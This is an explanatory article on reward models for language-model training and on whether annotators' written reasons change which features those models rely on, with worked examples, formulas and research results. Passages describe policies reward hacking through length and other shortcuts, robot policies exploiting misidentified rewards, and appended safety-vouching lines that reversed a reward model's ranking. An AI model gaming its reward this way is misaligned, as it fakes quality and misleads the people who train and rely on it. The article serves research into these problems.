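# Do explanations given during training change what reward models rely on?

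## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what an explanation adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers build one when people can recognise good outputs but cannot write a formula for quality. For example, no simple program computes whether an answer to a medical question is clear and sensibly cautious, so developers collect human judgments on a sample of answers and train a model to predict how people would judge the rest. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes several uses for these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model, the "policy", so that its outputs score higher. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model generates n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

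The human judgments are usually comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The choice records which answer won but not why, although the annotator often has a reason. Some researchers therefore collect the reasons too and train on them. Researchers disagree about what this changes in the resulting reward model.

### From a comparison to a score

A scalar reward model returns only a number. Developers usually take a transformer language model and replace its final layer, which would assign probabilities to the next word, with one that outputs a single value r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. No annotator ever supplies that value. Training works from the comparisons alone, through a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. *Preference Instability in Reward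 Models* (2026) gives the standard form, with y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all comparisons

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A explains blotting, cold water and detergent, and why the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain has gone. Answer B only recommends a stain remover. The annotator picks A. If the model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise A's score relative to B's. The push on the gap is proportional to the probability assigned to B, so it is more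 than twice as strong when the scores are swapped.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The loss never quite reaches zero. At a gap of 2.5 it is 0.08, and training can still lower it slightly by widening the gap on a pair the model already ranks correctly.

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it gives its verdict. Wu links the growing popularity of these models to the reasoning abilities of recent language models, which they can draw on, and also describes hybrids that return both a critique and a number. The critique is an obvious place for a generative model to explain its scoring, which a scalar model lacks.

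### Core features, spurious features and reliance

Annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, which tend to be longer. Thoroughness is a core feature, meaning a property of an output that is a real reason to prefer it. Length is a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with preferred outputs in the training data without being a reason to prefer them. Suppose every winning answer in a training set is both more thorough and 100 words longer than the losing one. A reward model could add 2 points for thoroughness and ignore length, or add 2 points per 100 words and ignore thoroughness. Either way, the winning answer scores 2 points higher in every pair, so the model assigns it a 0.88 probability of being preferred and has a loss of 0.13.

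If someone pads answer B with 100 words of repetition, the first model's score for B stays the same, while the second model's score rises by 2. A model's "reliance" on a feature is how much its score changes when that feature changes and all else stays fixed. A policy trained against the second model can gain the same points by rambling. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward score without making its outputs better. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases as familiar shortcuts, and warns that policy training can amplify them, a problem known as overoptimization. Other shortcuts are cruder. In one test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, adding a line vouching for safety to the end of the worse answer and a line warning of harm to the end of the better one was enough to reverse a reward model's ranking.

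Subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones does not isolate a reward model's reliance on length, because the two groups also differ in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the target as an average treatment effect, E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute of interest. To approximate such pairs, they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to flip the attribute, then rewrite the result to flip it back, and compared the scores of the two rewrites. Side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, then appear in both versions and cancel out, provided that they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.

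As a check, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews whose first letter was a vowel. An initial vowel should have about zero true effect on the score, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The plain average and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero as the typos became more frequent. On leading reward models of the time, the plain average gave a much larger effect for length than the double rewrite did, so they suspect that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. That is probably too strong as a general claim, but a correlation between score and length is poor evidence that a model relies on length.

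Another imperfect substitute is an attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, using gradients, attention weights or similar. Attention weights record how strongly a transformer layer uses each word as it builds its next representation. Deleting a heavily weighted word may not change the score, because a later layer can discard what an earlier one used, and the same information can reach the score by another path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions within some tolerance.

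In reward models, a component's attribution can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two measures for each of the 64 internal blocks in two openly available reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The attribution was the block's direct contribution to the final score. The intervention replaced the block's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured how far the score moved. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork comparison, the last feed-forward block had the largest attribution, 5.60, but almost no effect under intervention, while the first feed-forward block had an effect of 30.31. The exact figures deserve little weight because Nadaf used only one answer pair per quality dimension and tested internal blocks, not words. *Evaluating the Causal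 Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar problem with SHAP, a popular technique that divides a model's output among its features. In one language model and one task, most of the associations between attribution and measured effect were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What current reward models pick up

Real preference data contain odder regularities than length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, went looking for them with a measure called counterfactual memorization (CM):

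CM = E[P(y_w beats y_l), given that the pair was in the training data] − E[P(y_w beats y_l), given that it was not]

If the models reach 0.9 on a pair when they have trained on it and 0.4 when they haven't, the pair has a CM of 0.5. The first term measures how well the models fit a pair they have trained on, and the second how well they generalise to one they haven't. To estimate both, the team trained 25 scalar reward models per dataset on different random subsets, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of 5. They split the data by user so that no one's preferences would leak from the training pairs into the held-out ones.

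One dataset, PRISM, has about 1,400 users and 57,900 answer pairs, with answers from 21 language models. The other, COMMUNITY, has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, and one language model wrote all the answers. The team annotated each answer for 84 features, from sentence length to politeness to sycophancy, and added the datasets' own information about users and answers. They then trained a small neural network to predict each of the three quantities from the feature differences within a pair, and used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

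In PRISM, the strongest determinant of CM was which language model wrote the answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have recognised each model's style. When an answer from a generally favoured model lost, the reward models did much worse on that pair unless they had trained on it. COMMUNITY offers no such cue. There, pairs from users with at most a secondary education had high CM, and nearly all of those users came from a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as memorization of how the dataset was assembled, and they found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain it instead. However, recruitment wave and education coincide so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

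On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when the longer or more complex answer had won and poorly when it had lost. Training on a pair where it had lost corrected the error for that pair. The models therefore generalize a preference for longer or more complex answers and memorize the exceptions one by one. Among the PRISM pairs with the highest CM, winning answers were often brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalize a preference for answers that do what the user asked and have to memorize the cases where a refusal won.

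The reward models also memorized pairs that should have been easy to learn without memorization. After training, they best fitted the pairs where the user had expressed a strong preference. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, even when a model already ranks the pair correctly.

These models were small, with 1 billion parameters, although a reduced rerun at 3 billion gave strongly correlated results, and leading reward models also show persistent biases. The team trained for three epochs (passes through the data) even though accuracy on held-out data peaked after one, so ordinary practice probably produces less memorization. The annotated features explained only about a third of the variation in CM. As Verhoeven and colleagues say, the findings are associations. They show that performance varies with length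 and house style, but not how far a score would move if only the length changed.

Both datasets include users' written comments, which these reward models never used. PRISM users gave feedback on whole conversations, and some COMMUNITY users explained why they had chosen one answer over the others.

### Reasons as privileged information

A note like that exists only for the training pairs, so the reward model has none to use when it later scores thousands of new answers. Learning theorists call this privileged information, meaning information that is available during training but not when the trained model is in use. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*. Biopsy results help train an image classifier and can change how it learns, but the trained classifier must work from routine, non-invasive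 scans alone.

Bokov and colleagues separate two questions that earlier theory ran together. One is the potential of the information, meaning how much better a predictor would do if it could always see it. The other is how much of that advantage survives once the information is gone. A reason such as "A is correct and B is not" has enormous potential in this sense and may pass on nothing at all, since it merely restates the label. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn of exactly this leak in free-form explanations. They define an explanation loosely, as what a person would write if asked why a data point has its label. For a comparison that means why A beat B, and the answer can take several forms:

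- A highlight marks the parts of an answer that mattered. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) dragged a cursor over passages, green for liked and red for disliked, and gave reasons for the marks before they ranked the two answers.
- A named feature picks out the property that decided the matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a person comparing two mushrooms might answer "spice level" and "color".
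- A free-text rationale is a sentence or two of ordinary prose: "A tells you to keep the shirt out of the dryer." *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds rationales to preference pairs because labels alone can teach incorrect cues, and has language models write them, which is far cheaper than paying people.
- A critique assesses an output's strengths and faults at greater length. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws general criteria out of human critiques and uses them to train a generative reward model, which then scores without any human critique to hand.
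- A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), the sum over criteria c_k of each weight times the answer's score on that criterion. Many systems keep the rubric at hand while scoring, and in that case it is no longer privileged.

Forms of explanation differ in what they can convey. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, point out that a highlight shows only which words matter. It cannot supply background knowledge, such as the fact that heat sets a stain. Explanations also take time to give. In one experiment they cite, annotators took twice as long when they had to add highlights to their labels.

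### Four places where a reason can enter training

Explanation supervision is any training signal built from rationales or critiques in addition to the labels. The finished model does not receive these explanations as input, so they can influence it only indirectly.

One approach uses a second predictor that receives the reason as input. In "generalized distillation", from *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), a teacher trains on the privileged description, and a student learns to reproduce the teacher's graded predictions from the ordinary input. In the wine stain example, a teacher given the annotator's note might assign 0.95 to answer A, and the student would train towards 0.95 from the two answers alone. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) combines the teacher and student in one network, where shared layers feed two output heads, one with access to the privileged information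 and one without. Training the privileged head shapes the shared layers, and only the ordinary head is used after training.

A simpler method is to add an auxiliary loss, a training objective alongside the main one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model for an agent that must reach a goal without collisions, and adds a weighted reason loss to the preference loss, giving L_pref + α · L_reason. The hope is that layers supporting both tasks will represent what the reason is about, but nothing forces the score to use that representation. Hase and Bansal reviewed the early work that trained language models to generate explanations as a side task and found that none of it improved performance on the main task. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations with no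 effect on its answers.

Constraints on the model's internals are meant to close that gap. Hartmann and Sonntag describe the usual version for highlights, which penalises the distance between the human highlight a_i and the model's attribution â_i for each word, making the total loss L_label + Σ dist(a_i, â_i). This method has the same problem as attributions themselves, since training may change the attention weights without changing what the model relies on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that it remains mostly unclear how an explanation's faithfulness relates to how much a model gains from it.

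*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) constrains the score itself with a method called ReCouPLe, which splits the reward into a part along the stated reason, r∥, and a remainder, r⊥. One loss requires r∥ alone to account for the annotator's choice, and another applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to the sum. A third penalises the model when r∥ exceeds a set share of the total, because otherwise the whole reward could collapse into r∥. If the stated reason is "thorough", length should end up in r⊥, as long as the model's representation separates length from thoroughness.

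The last approach changes the training examples and leaves the model and its loss unchanged. When a person names spice level and colour as decisive, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* treats the mushrooms' other features as unimportant for that comparison, swaps their values and keeps the label. This creates new training pairs without extra human effort. The equivalent for the wine stain would be to pad answer B until it is longer than A and still record A as the winner. A model that favours longer answers would get this pair wrong, which would increase its loss. The method can fail because it assumes that unmentioned features didn't matter, and people do not always mention everything that swayed them.

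On one view, explanations change which features the trained model relies on, because they identify the core feature when the labels fit several features equally well. Such a model should still rank answers correctly when the longer answer isn't the more thorough one, and should be harder for a policy to exploit.

On the other view, explanations mainly let a model learn the same thing from less data. Similarly, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) found that asking people which feature mattered recovered the correct reward faster than comparisons alone. If so, a model trained only on labels would catch up given enough comparisons, and would then rely on the same shortcuts as a model trained with explanations.

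## The case that explanations change which features a model uses

People who think explanations change which features a model uses argue that a model trained only on labels would not learn the same features from more comparisons. Extra comparisons help a model distinguish two features only if the features favor different options in some of the pairs, and ordinary preference data may contain few such pairs. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model that scores redness fits all the labels but later ranks a small red box above a large blue one. On this view, a short rationale that mentions the large box carries "exactly the causal signal the model is missing".

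The argument has four premises:

1. A comparison carries at most one bit of information.
2. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and they can rely on different features.
3. A stated reason is incompatible with some of those functions.
4. A model whose training enforces the reason therefore ends up relying on different features from a model that learned from labels alone.

### From one bit to many reward functions

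The one-bit limit comes from information theory. If answer A has probability p of winning, the result carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. That is at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely to win, and 0.53 bits when A has an 88% chance. A reason can carry more. If an annotator was equally likely to name any of eight features, naming one adds three bits.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) built a method on this difference in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. A user watches a robot perform a task once and requests an improvement, such as moving farther from the stove. The reward model is then trained to score the improved movement above both the original and the other improvements that the user could have requested but didn't. In a study with people and a real robot, this method earned subjective scores 23.9%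 higher than learning from comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. These gains are consistent with either view, because a richer signal can speed up learning without changing what the model finally learns.

The views differ on the second premise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For instance, in the earlier example, let the reward be r = a·T + b·L, where T is thoroughness and L is length in hundreds of words. If every winning answer is one unit more thorough and 100 words longer than the losing one, the gap between the scores is a + b in every pair. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore fit equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not change that. Something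 other than the labels has to determine the split between a and b, such as the network's starting weights or how easily it can compute each feature.

Now suppose the annotators say they chose the winners for being thorough. If training turns this into the constraint b = 0, only (2, 0) remains. Padding an answer with 100 words used to add b points and now adds nothing. The constraint does not improve the loss on the training pairs, and it would not improve accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. If the view is right, ordinary held-out accuracy will therefore not show the benefit of explanations.

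### What comparisons alone produced

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how far a reward model can go wrong while still predicting comparisons well. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, from which they generated 52,326 comparisons per task. The model's inputs contained everything needed to recover the true reward. They fitted a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained one policy on the network's scores and another on the true reward.

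| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training cannot explain these failures, because the learned rewards ranked the bad policies above the good ones. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy moved the joints far faster than anything in those data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities, the policy improved dramatically, and it got worse almost in proportion to how many they left in. This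 is good evidence that the irrelevant inputs caused the failures, since the experiment changed them directly. They suggest asking people which features are spurious, which is one kind of explanation.

The other two tasks fit the argument less well. In the feeding task, the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, where the two are equal, and the policy learned to carry the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. An annotator who highlighted the spoon's position would have highlighted the input that the model was already misusing. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help either. On the scratching task, Tien and colleagues removed them, added more data and used a larger network, and the policy still failed. An explanation can only help if the model can represent what it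 refers to, and the scratching policy improved sharply once the reward model had an extra input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

In the same experiments, validation accuracy did not always reveal which reward models would produce worse policies. With noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

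Similar trouble can arise with text. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a preference dataset like a medical study in which the prompt and answers are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Predicting choices about new answers then requires assumptions from causal inference. One is that no hidden factor affects both which texts people see and how they judge them. Another, "latent positivity", is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. If no answer is both complete and brief, one cannot tell from the data which of the two properties people care about.

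To test the second assumption, they took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, and varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in training. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one answer was rated higher for truthfulness and the other for following instructions, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the problem is a realistic one.

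The training correlation accounts for only seven of the roughly twelve points that the reward models lose on opposed pairs. They lose the other five even with no correlation in training, probably because those pairs are harder. Truthfulness and following instructions are also both core features here, so the models gave the wrong weight to real reasons, which is a milder fault than relying on a spurious feature.

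Hidden factors did more harm in a second experiment, where some simulated users judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When each group saw only the prompts that suited its goal, all three types of reward model scored below 55% on the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for rationales, which could reveal such goals. For correlated features, however, they mainly recommend collecting comparisons that vary one feature at a time. Their work supports their account of the problem more firmly than it supports explanations as a solution.

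### The first methods that enforced a reason

The experiments that made the idea popular are older than current reward models and used much smaller networks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained ordinary classifiers and let annotators mark parts of the input as irrelevant. The loss was:

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

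The first part is the usual classification loss, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The middle part contains the explanation. A_nd is 1 if an annotator has marked input d of example n, such as a pixel, as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would move if that input changed slightly, so only marked inputs that influence the output add to this part of the loss. The weight λ₁ was 1,000 in most experiments, which made the first two parts similar in size. The last part is a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights θ_i small.

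Ross and colleagues chose to reduce the influence of irrelevant inputs rather than increase the influence of relevant ones. Even a relevant pixel can have a gradient near zero when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

In the thoroughness example, the derivative of the reward with respect to length is b, so the penalty is λ₁b². Any split of a total of 2 between a and b fits the labels equally well, so even a small penalty will push b towards zero. This helps explain why a few explanations might have a large effect when the labels are truly ambiguous.

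To create such ambiguity, Ross and colleagues took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit (255 − 25y for digit y). In the test images, the shade was random. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 99.6% on the altered training images but 55% on the altered test images. After annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level. More training images of the same kind could not have exposed the shortcut, because the shade would still have predicted the digit perfectly.

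A second experiment used tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules: the four corners matched, or three pixels in the top row all differed. The network learned the corner rule every time. When a penalty discouraged it from relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. Annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to cause this switch if every training batch included some of them.

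The coloured images also support the rival view. When the annotations marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, they pointed to the rule the network would have learned anyway, and it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. So the same penalty can change which feature the network uses or only speed up learning, depending on whether the annotations match the network's default rule.

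In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated rooms, with an auxiliary loss for predicting short sentences about the objects and about why a choice was right or wrong. Unlike Ross and colleagues, who needed to know which pixels to penalise, they did not directly constrain which inputs the agents used. The agents never received the sentences as input, so they did not need them after training.

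The most informative experiment used rooms with four objects, one of which had a unique colour, shape and texture. Agents earned a reward for choosing that object, and any of the three features was enough to identify it. The explanations mentioned only colour for some agents, only shape for others, and only texture for the rest. In the test rooms, each feature singled out a different object.

Without explanations, agents chose the object with the odd colour 55.4% of the time, the odd shape 24.2% and the odd texture 15.4%. Agents trained with explanations about colour chose the odd colour 95.5% of the time. Those trained with explanations about shape chose the odd shape 87.5% of the time, and those trained with explanations about texture chose the odd texture 86.2% of the time. Every group trained in the same kind of room with the same rewards, and only the feature in the explanations differed.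 Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to showing directly that explanations change which features a model uses.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran controls on their other tasks. Sentences drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, so the extra loss did not help simply by reducing overfitting. Reconstructing the whole image could not replace explanations, even though it supplies far more information. Supplying the explanations as inputs did not help, and it interfered with learning to predict them. When only the easiest features mattered, explanations made no difference. In the basic tasks, the agents learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task, which suggests a mechanism in which the network has already learned to represent shape and texture while its behaviour is still developing.

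Lampinen and colleagues' most dramatic result is less relevant here because rewards alone could in principle teach the task. In three-dimensional rooms where only one feature was unique, agents succeeded 92.7% of the time with explanations and 29.5% without, and this gap may reflect faster learning. The test with three confounded features does not have this problem, but it had only three training runs per condition. Its explanations also came from a program that was always right and always used the same few phrases, and no group of annotators would be that accurate or consistent. Explanations helped in this test, whereas in the early language-model studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed, learning to write explanations did not improve performance on the main task. Lampinen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may benefit more because the right abstractions are harder to discover there,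 which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) asked when explanations should help. Their theory starts with a class H of possible models. An explanation is any quantity g(h, x) computed from a model h at an input x, such as its gradient, and a constraint is a set C(x) of acceptable values. A loss φ(h, x) is zero when the explanation is in C(x) and positive otherwise. The models whose average φ is at most τ form a smaller class, H_φ,τ. In the thoroughness example, H contains every pair of weights (a, b), and H_φ,τ contains only the pairs with b near zero.

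Their main theorem concerns the model h that best fits n labelled examples while meeting the constraint on k examples with explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ:

err(h) ≤ err(h*_τ−ε) + 2R_n(H_φ,τ+ε) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

The first term on the right is the error of the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. It can be large if the explanations are wrong, because they may exclude every good model. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on n examples. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and ε is a margin that depends on k. The ordinary bound without explanations has the same form but uses the full class H instead of the smaller one, so explanations help by reducing R_n.

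Constraining the weights of a linear model with many inputs to within an angle τ of the correct direction multiplies the bound on R_n by about sin τ, under an idealised data distribution. At 0.1 radians, this reduces the bound to about a tenth. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, achieving the same reduction with labels alone would take about 100 times as many examples.

This theorem is about learning faster, and Pukdee and colleagues note that the benefit fades as labels accumulate, since R_n goes to zero with or without the constraint. The theorem also bounds error only on the training distribution. A model that relies on length and one that relies on thoroughness may have exactly the same error on that distribution, so the bound does not distinguish them.

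A smaller result in the same paper gives the view some support. If a model satisfies the constraint on the k examples with explanations, then its average φ on new inputs from the same distribution is at most 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k), where G is the set of functions that φ can form. This bound applies to the model's gradients, not its accuracy, and adding labels does not tighten it. It does not cover a swapped test, where the inputs come from a different distribution, unless the model is linear and so has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradient can change from one input to the next.

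Their simulations with two-layer networks show both effects. Explanations reduced error most when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a method that used no explanations reached similar error, but its gradients remained further from those of the target function. The networks therefore computed their answers differently despite having similar error, although the team did not test whether this difference mattered under a shift in the data.

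### Where the premises are weakest

The argument would lose little if it dropped its first premise, the one-bit limit on each label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links causal confusion to the small amount of information in each label, but comparisons are cheap to collect and their information adds up. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) even proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. This is because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, while demonstrations and corrections only constrain those with the same starting point. However, the proof lets people compare every possible pair, and the real constraint is the choice of pairs. A thousand comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones give no information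 about whether size or colour matters.

Ambiguity in the reward may also be harmless, as it is when two reward functions differ only by a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that people's comparisons completely determine the best policy if they can observe everything relevant and choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs cases in which two reward functions produce identical preferences between short segments of behaviour but favour different actions. Annotators of language models usually compare whole answers, so these cases have limited bearing on their comparisons.

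A better reply is that the positive result assumes known choice probabilities for every possible pair, which no real dataset provides. The second premise is therefore a claim about data rather than logic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that unlimited data could in principle have separated the two ratings in their own experiment. Real datasets may also contain some pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer. If enough such pairs would eventually correct a preference for length, then explanations only reduce the amount of data needed.

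Reasons can mislead. An annotator may give a respectable reason for a choice that was actually based on length, and a vague reason such as "more helpful" rules out almost nothing. In Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, a false reason raises the first term, and adding labels cannot lower it. Defenders answer that a reason doesn't have to be complete or exact to be useful. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* treats the choice of what to mention as evidence, since people tend to mention what matters to them. Ross and colleagues used a soft penalty because annotations may be imprecise, so strong evidence in the labels can override a bad annotation. Pukdee and colleagues also improved accuracy on two text datasets with crude explanations from simple hand-written rules, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. These replies address random error better than systematic error.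 If most annotators praise thoroughness when length swayed them, most of the explanations will be wrong in the same way.

The last premise is the riskiest, because a model can satisfy an explanation loss without changing how it computes its score. In Pukdee and colleagues' two-layer networks, a plain gradient penalty similar to Ross and colleagues' failed to carry the constraint over to new inputs. They did better with a method that repeatedly pulls the model back towards the constrained class, using unlabelled data as well. The best evidence that explanations can change the computation comes from the experiments on altered digits and on rooms with three confounded features. The researchers broke the link between the features and measured what the models did, so the results don't depend on trusting any gradient or generated sentence. However, both experiments trained small networks from scratch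 and used explanations that were correct by construction. A reward model built from a large language model already represents thousands of features before explanation training begins, and later tests of gradient penalties have to show whether explanations can still change which features it uses.

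## The case that explanations mainly speed up learning

On the rival view, a reason does carry more information than a label, but the extra information mainly helps a model learn faster, and a model trained on labels alone catches up once it has enough comparisons.

According to this argument, explanations can change how fast training reaches the best predictor but not which predictor is best. A deployed reward model receives a prompt and an answer without an annotator's note, so its score can depend only on those two inputs, and the data distribution determines the best possible prediction from them. Suppose that 60% of annotators judge the two wine-stain answers by thoroughness and pick A with probability 0.95, while the other 40% want a short answer and pick A with probability 0.2. Without information about which kind of annotator is judging, a model does best by predicting 0.6 × 0.95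 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. Written reasons would reveal the two groups during training, but the best prediction after deployment would still be 0.65, and a model trained on enough comparisons without explanations would reach the same figure.

*Transfer and Marginalize* proves the general version of the middle step. Let a be the privileged information. Among all predictors that do not receive a, the one closest on average to the fully informed prediction p(y|x, a) is:

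p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x, a) p(a|x) da

Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The target of ordinary training with a log loss is already p(y|x), so privileged information does not introduce a new one. Bokov and colleagues made a similar point in September 2026, writing that the information changes how a predictor is learned but not what it may use after deployment.

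### Why a teacher's comments could save so many examples

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) motivate the method by arguing that people need far fewer training examples than machines because they have teachers, who add explanations, comparisons and metaphors to the correct answers. The goal is the same as in ordinary learning, to find the rule with the fewest errors on the ordinary input, and only the information the learner receives during training changes.

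The original method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts a flat boundary between two classes and leaves as wide a margin as it can. For each training example i, the boundary must satisfy:

y_i(w · z_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i

Here y_i is +1 or −1, z_i represents the example, and w and b define the boundary. The nonnegative slack ξ_i is how far the example may fall short of the margin, and a slack above 1 puts the example on the wrong side of the boundary. Every slack is zero when the classes separate cleanly. Otherwise, the machine has to estimate a slack for each example as well as w and b, so it has more unknowns than examples.

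When the n training examples are cleanly separable, the bound on the learned rule's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When they are noisy, the bound on the gap between its error and that of the best available rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about 100 examples in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

The difference comes from how quickly data can eliminate a bad rule. If a perfect rule exists, one mistake is enough to reject a candidate, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 examples without a mistake. If the best rule is itself wrong 20% of the time because of noise, one mistake isn't enough to reject a candidate, so the learner has to compare error rates. Over 100 examples, the measured error rate of a rule that is wrong 20% of the time typically varies by about 4 percentage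 points by chance. Reducing that variation to 0.4 points takes 10,000 examples.

Vapnik and Izmailov suspected that the unknown slacks were responsible, so they considered an "Oracle" teacher who supplies the slack that each example would have under the best rule. A candidate that exceeds its allowance on any example is then out, much as in the separable case. With probability at least 1 − η, and up to a logarithmic factor, the result is:

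error ≤ error of the best rule + O((h − ln η) / n)

Here h is the VC dimension, which measures capacity as the size of the largest set of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. With the oracle's help, the second term now shrinks like 1/n, but the first term is unchanged, so even an oracle only brings the learner to the best rule sooner.

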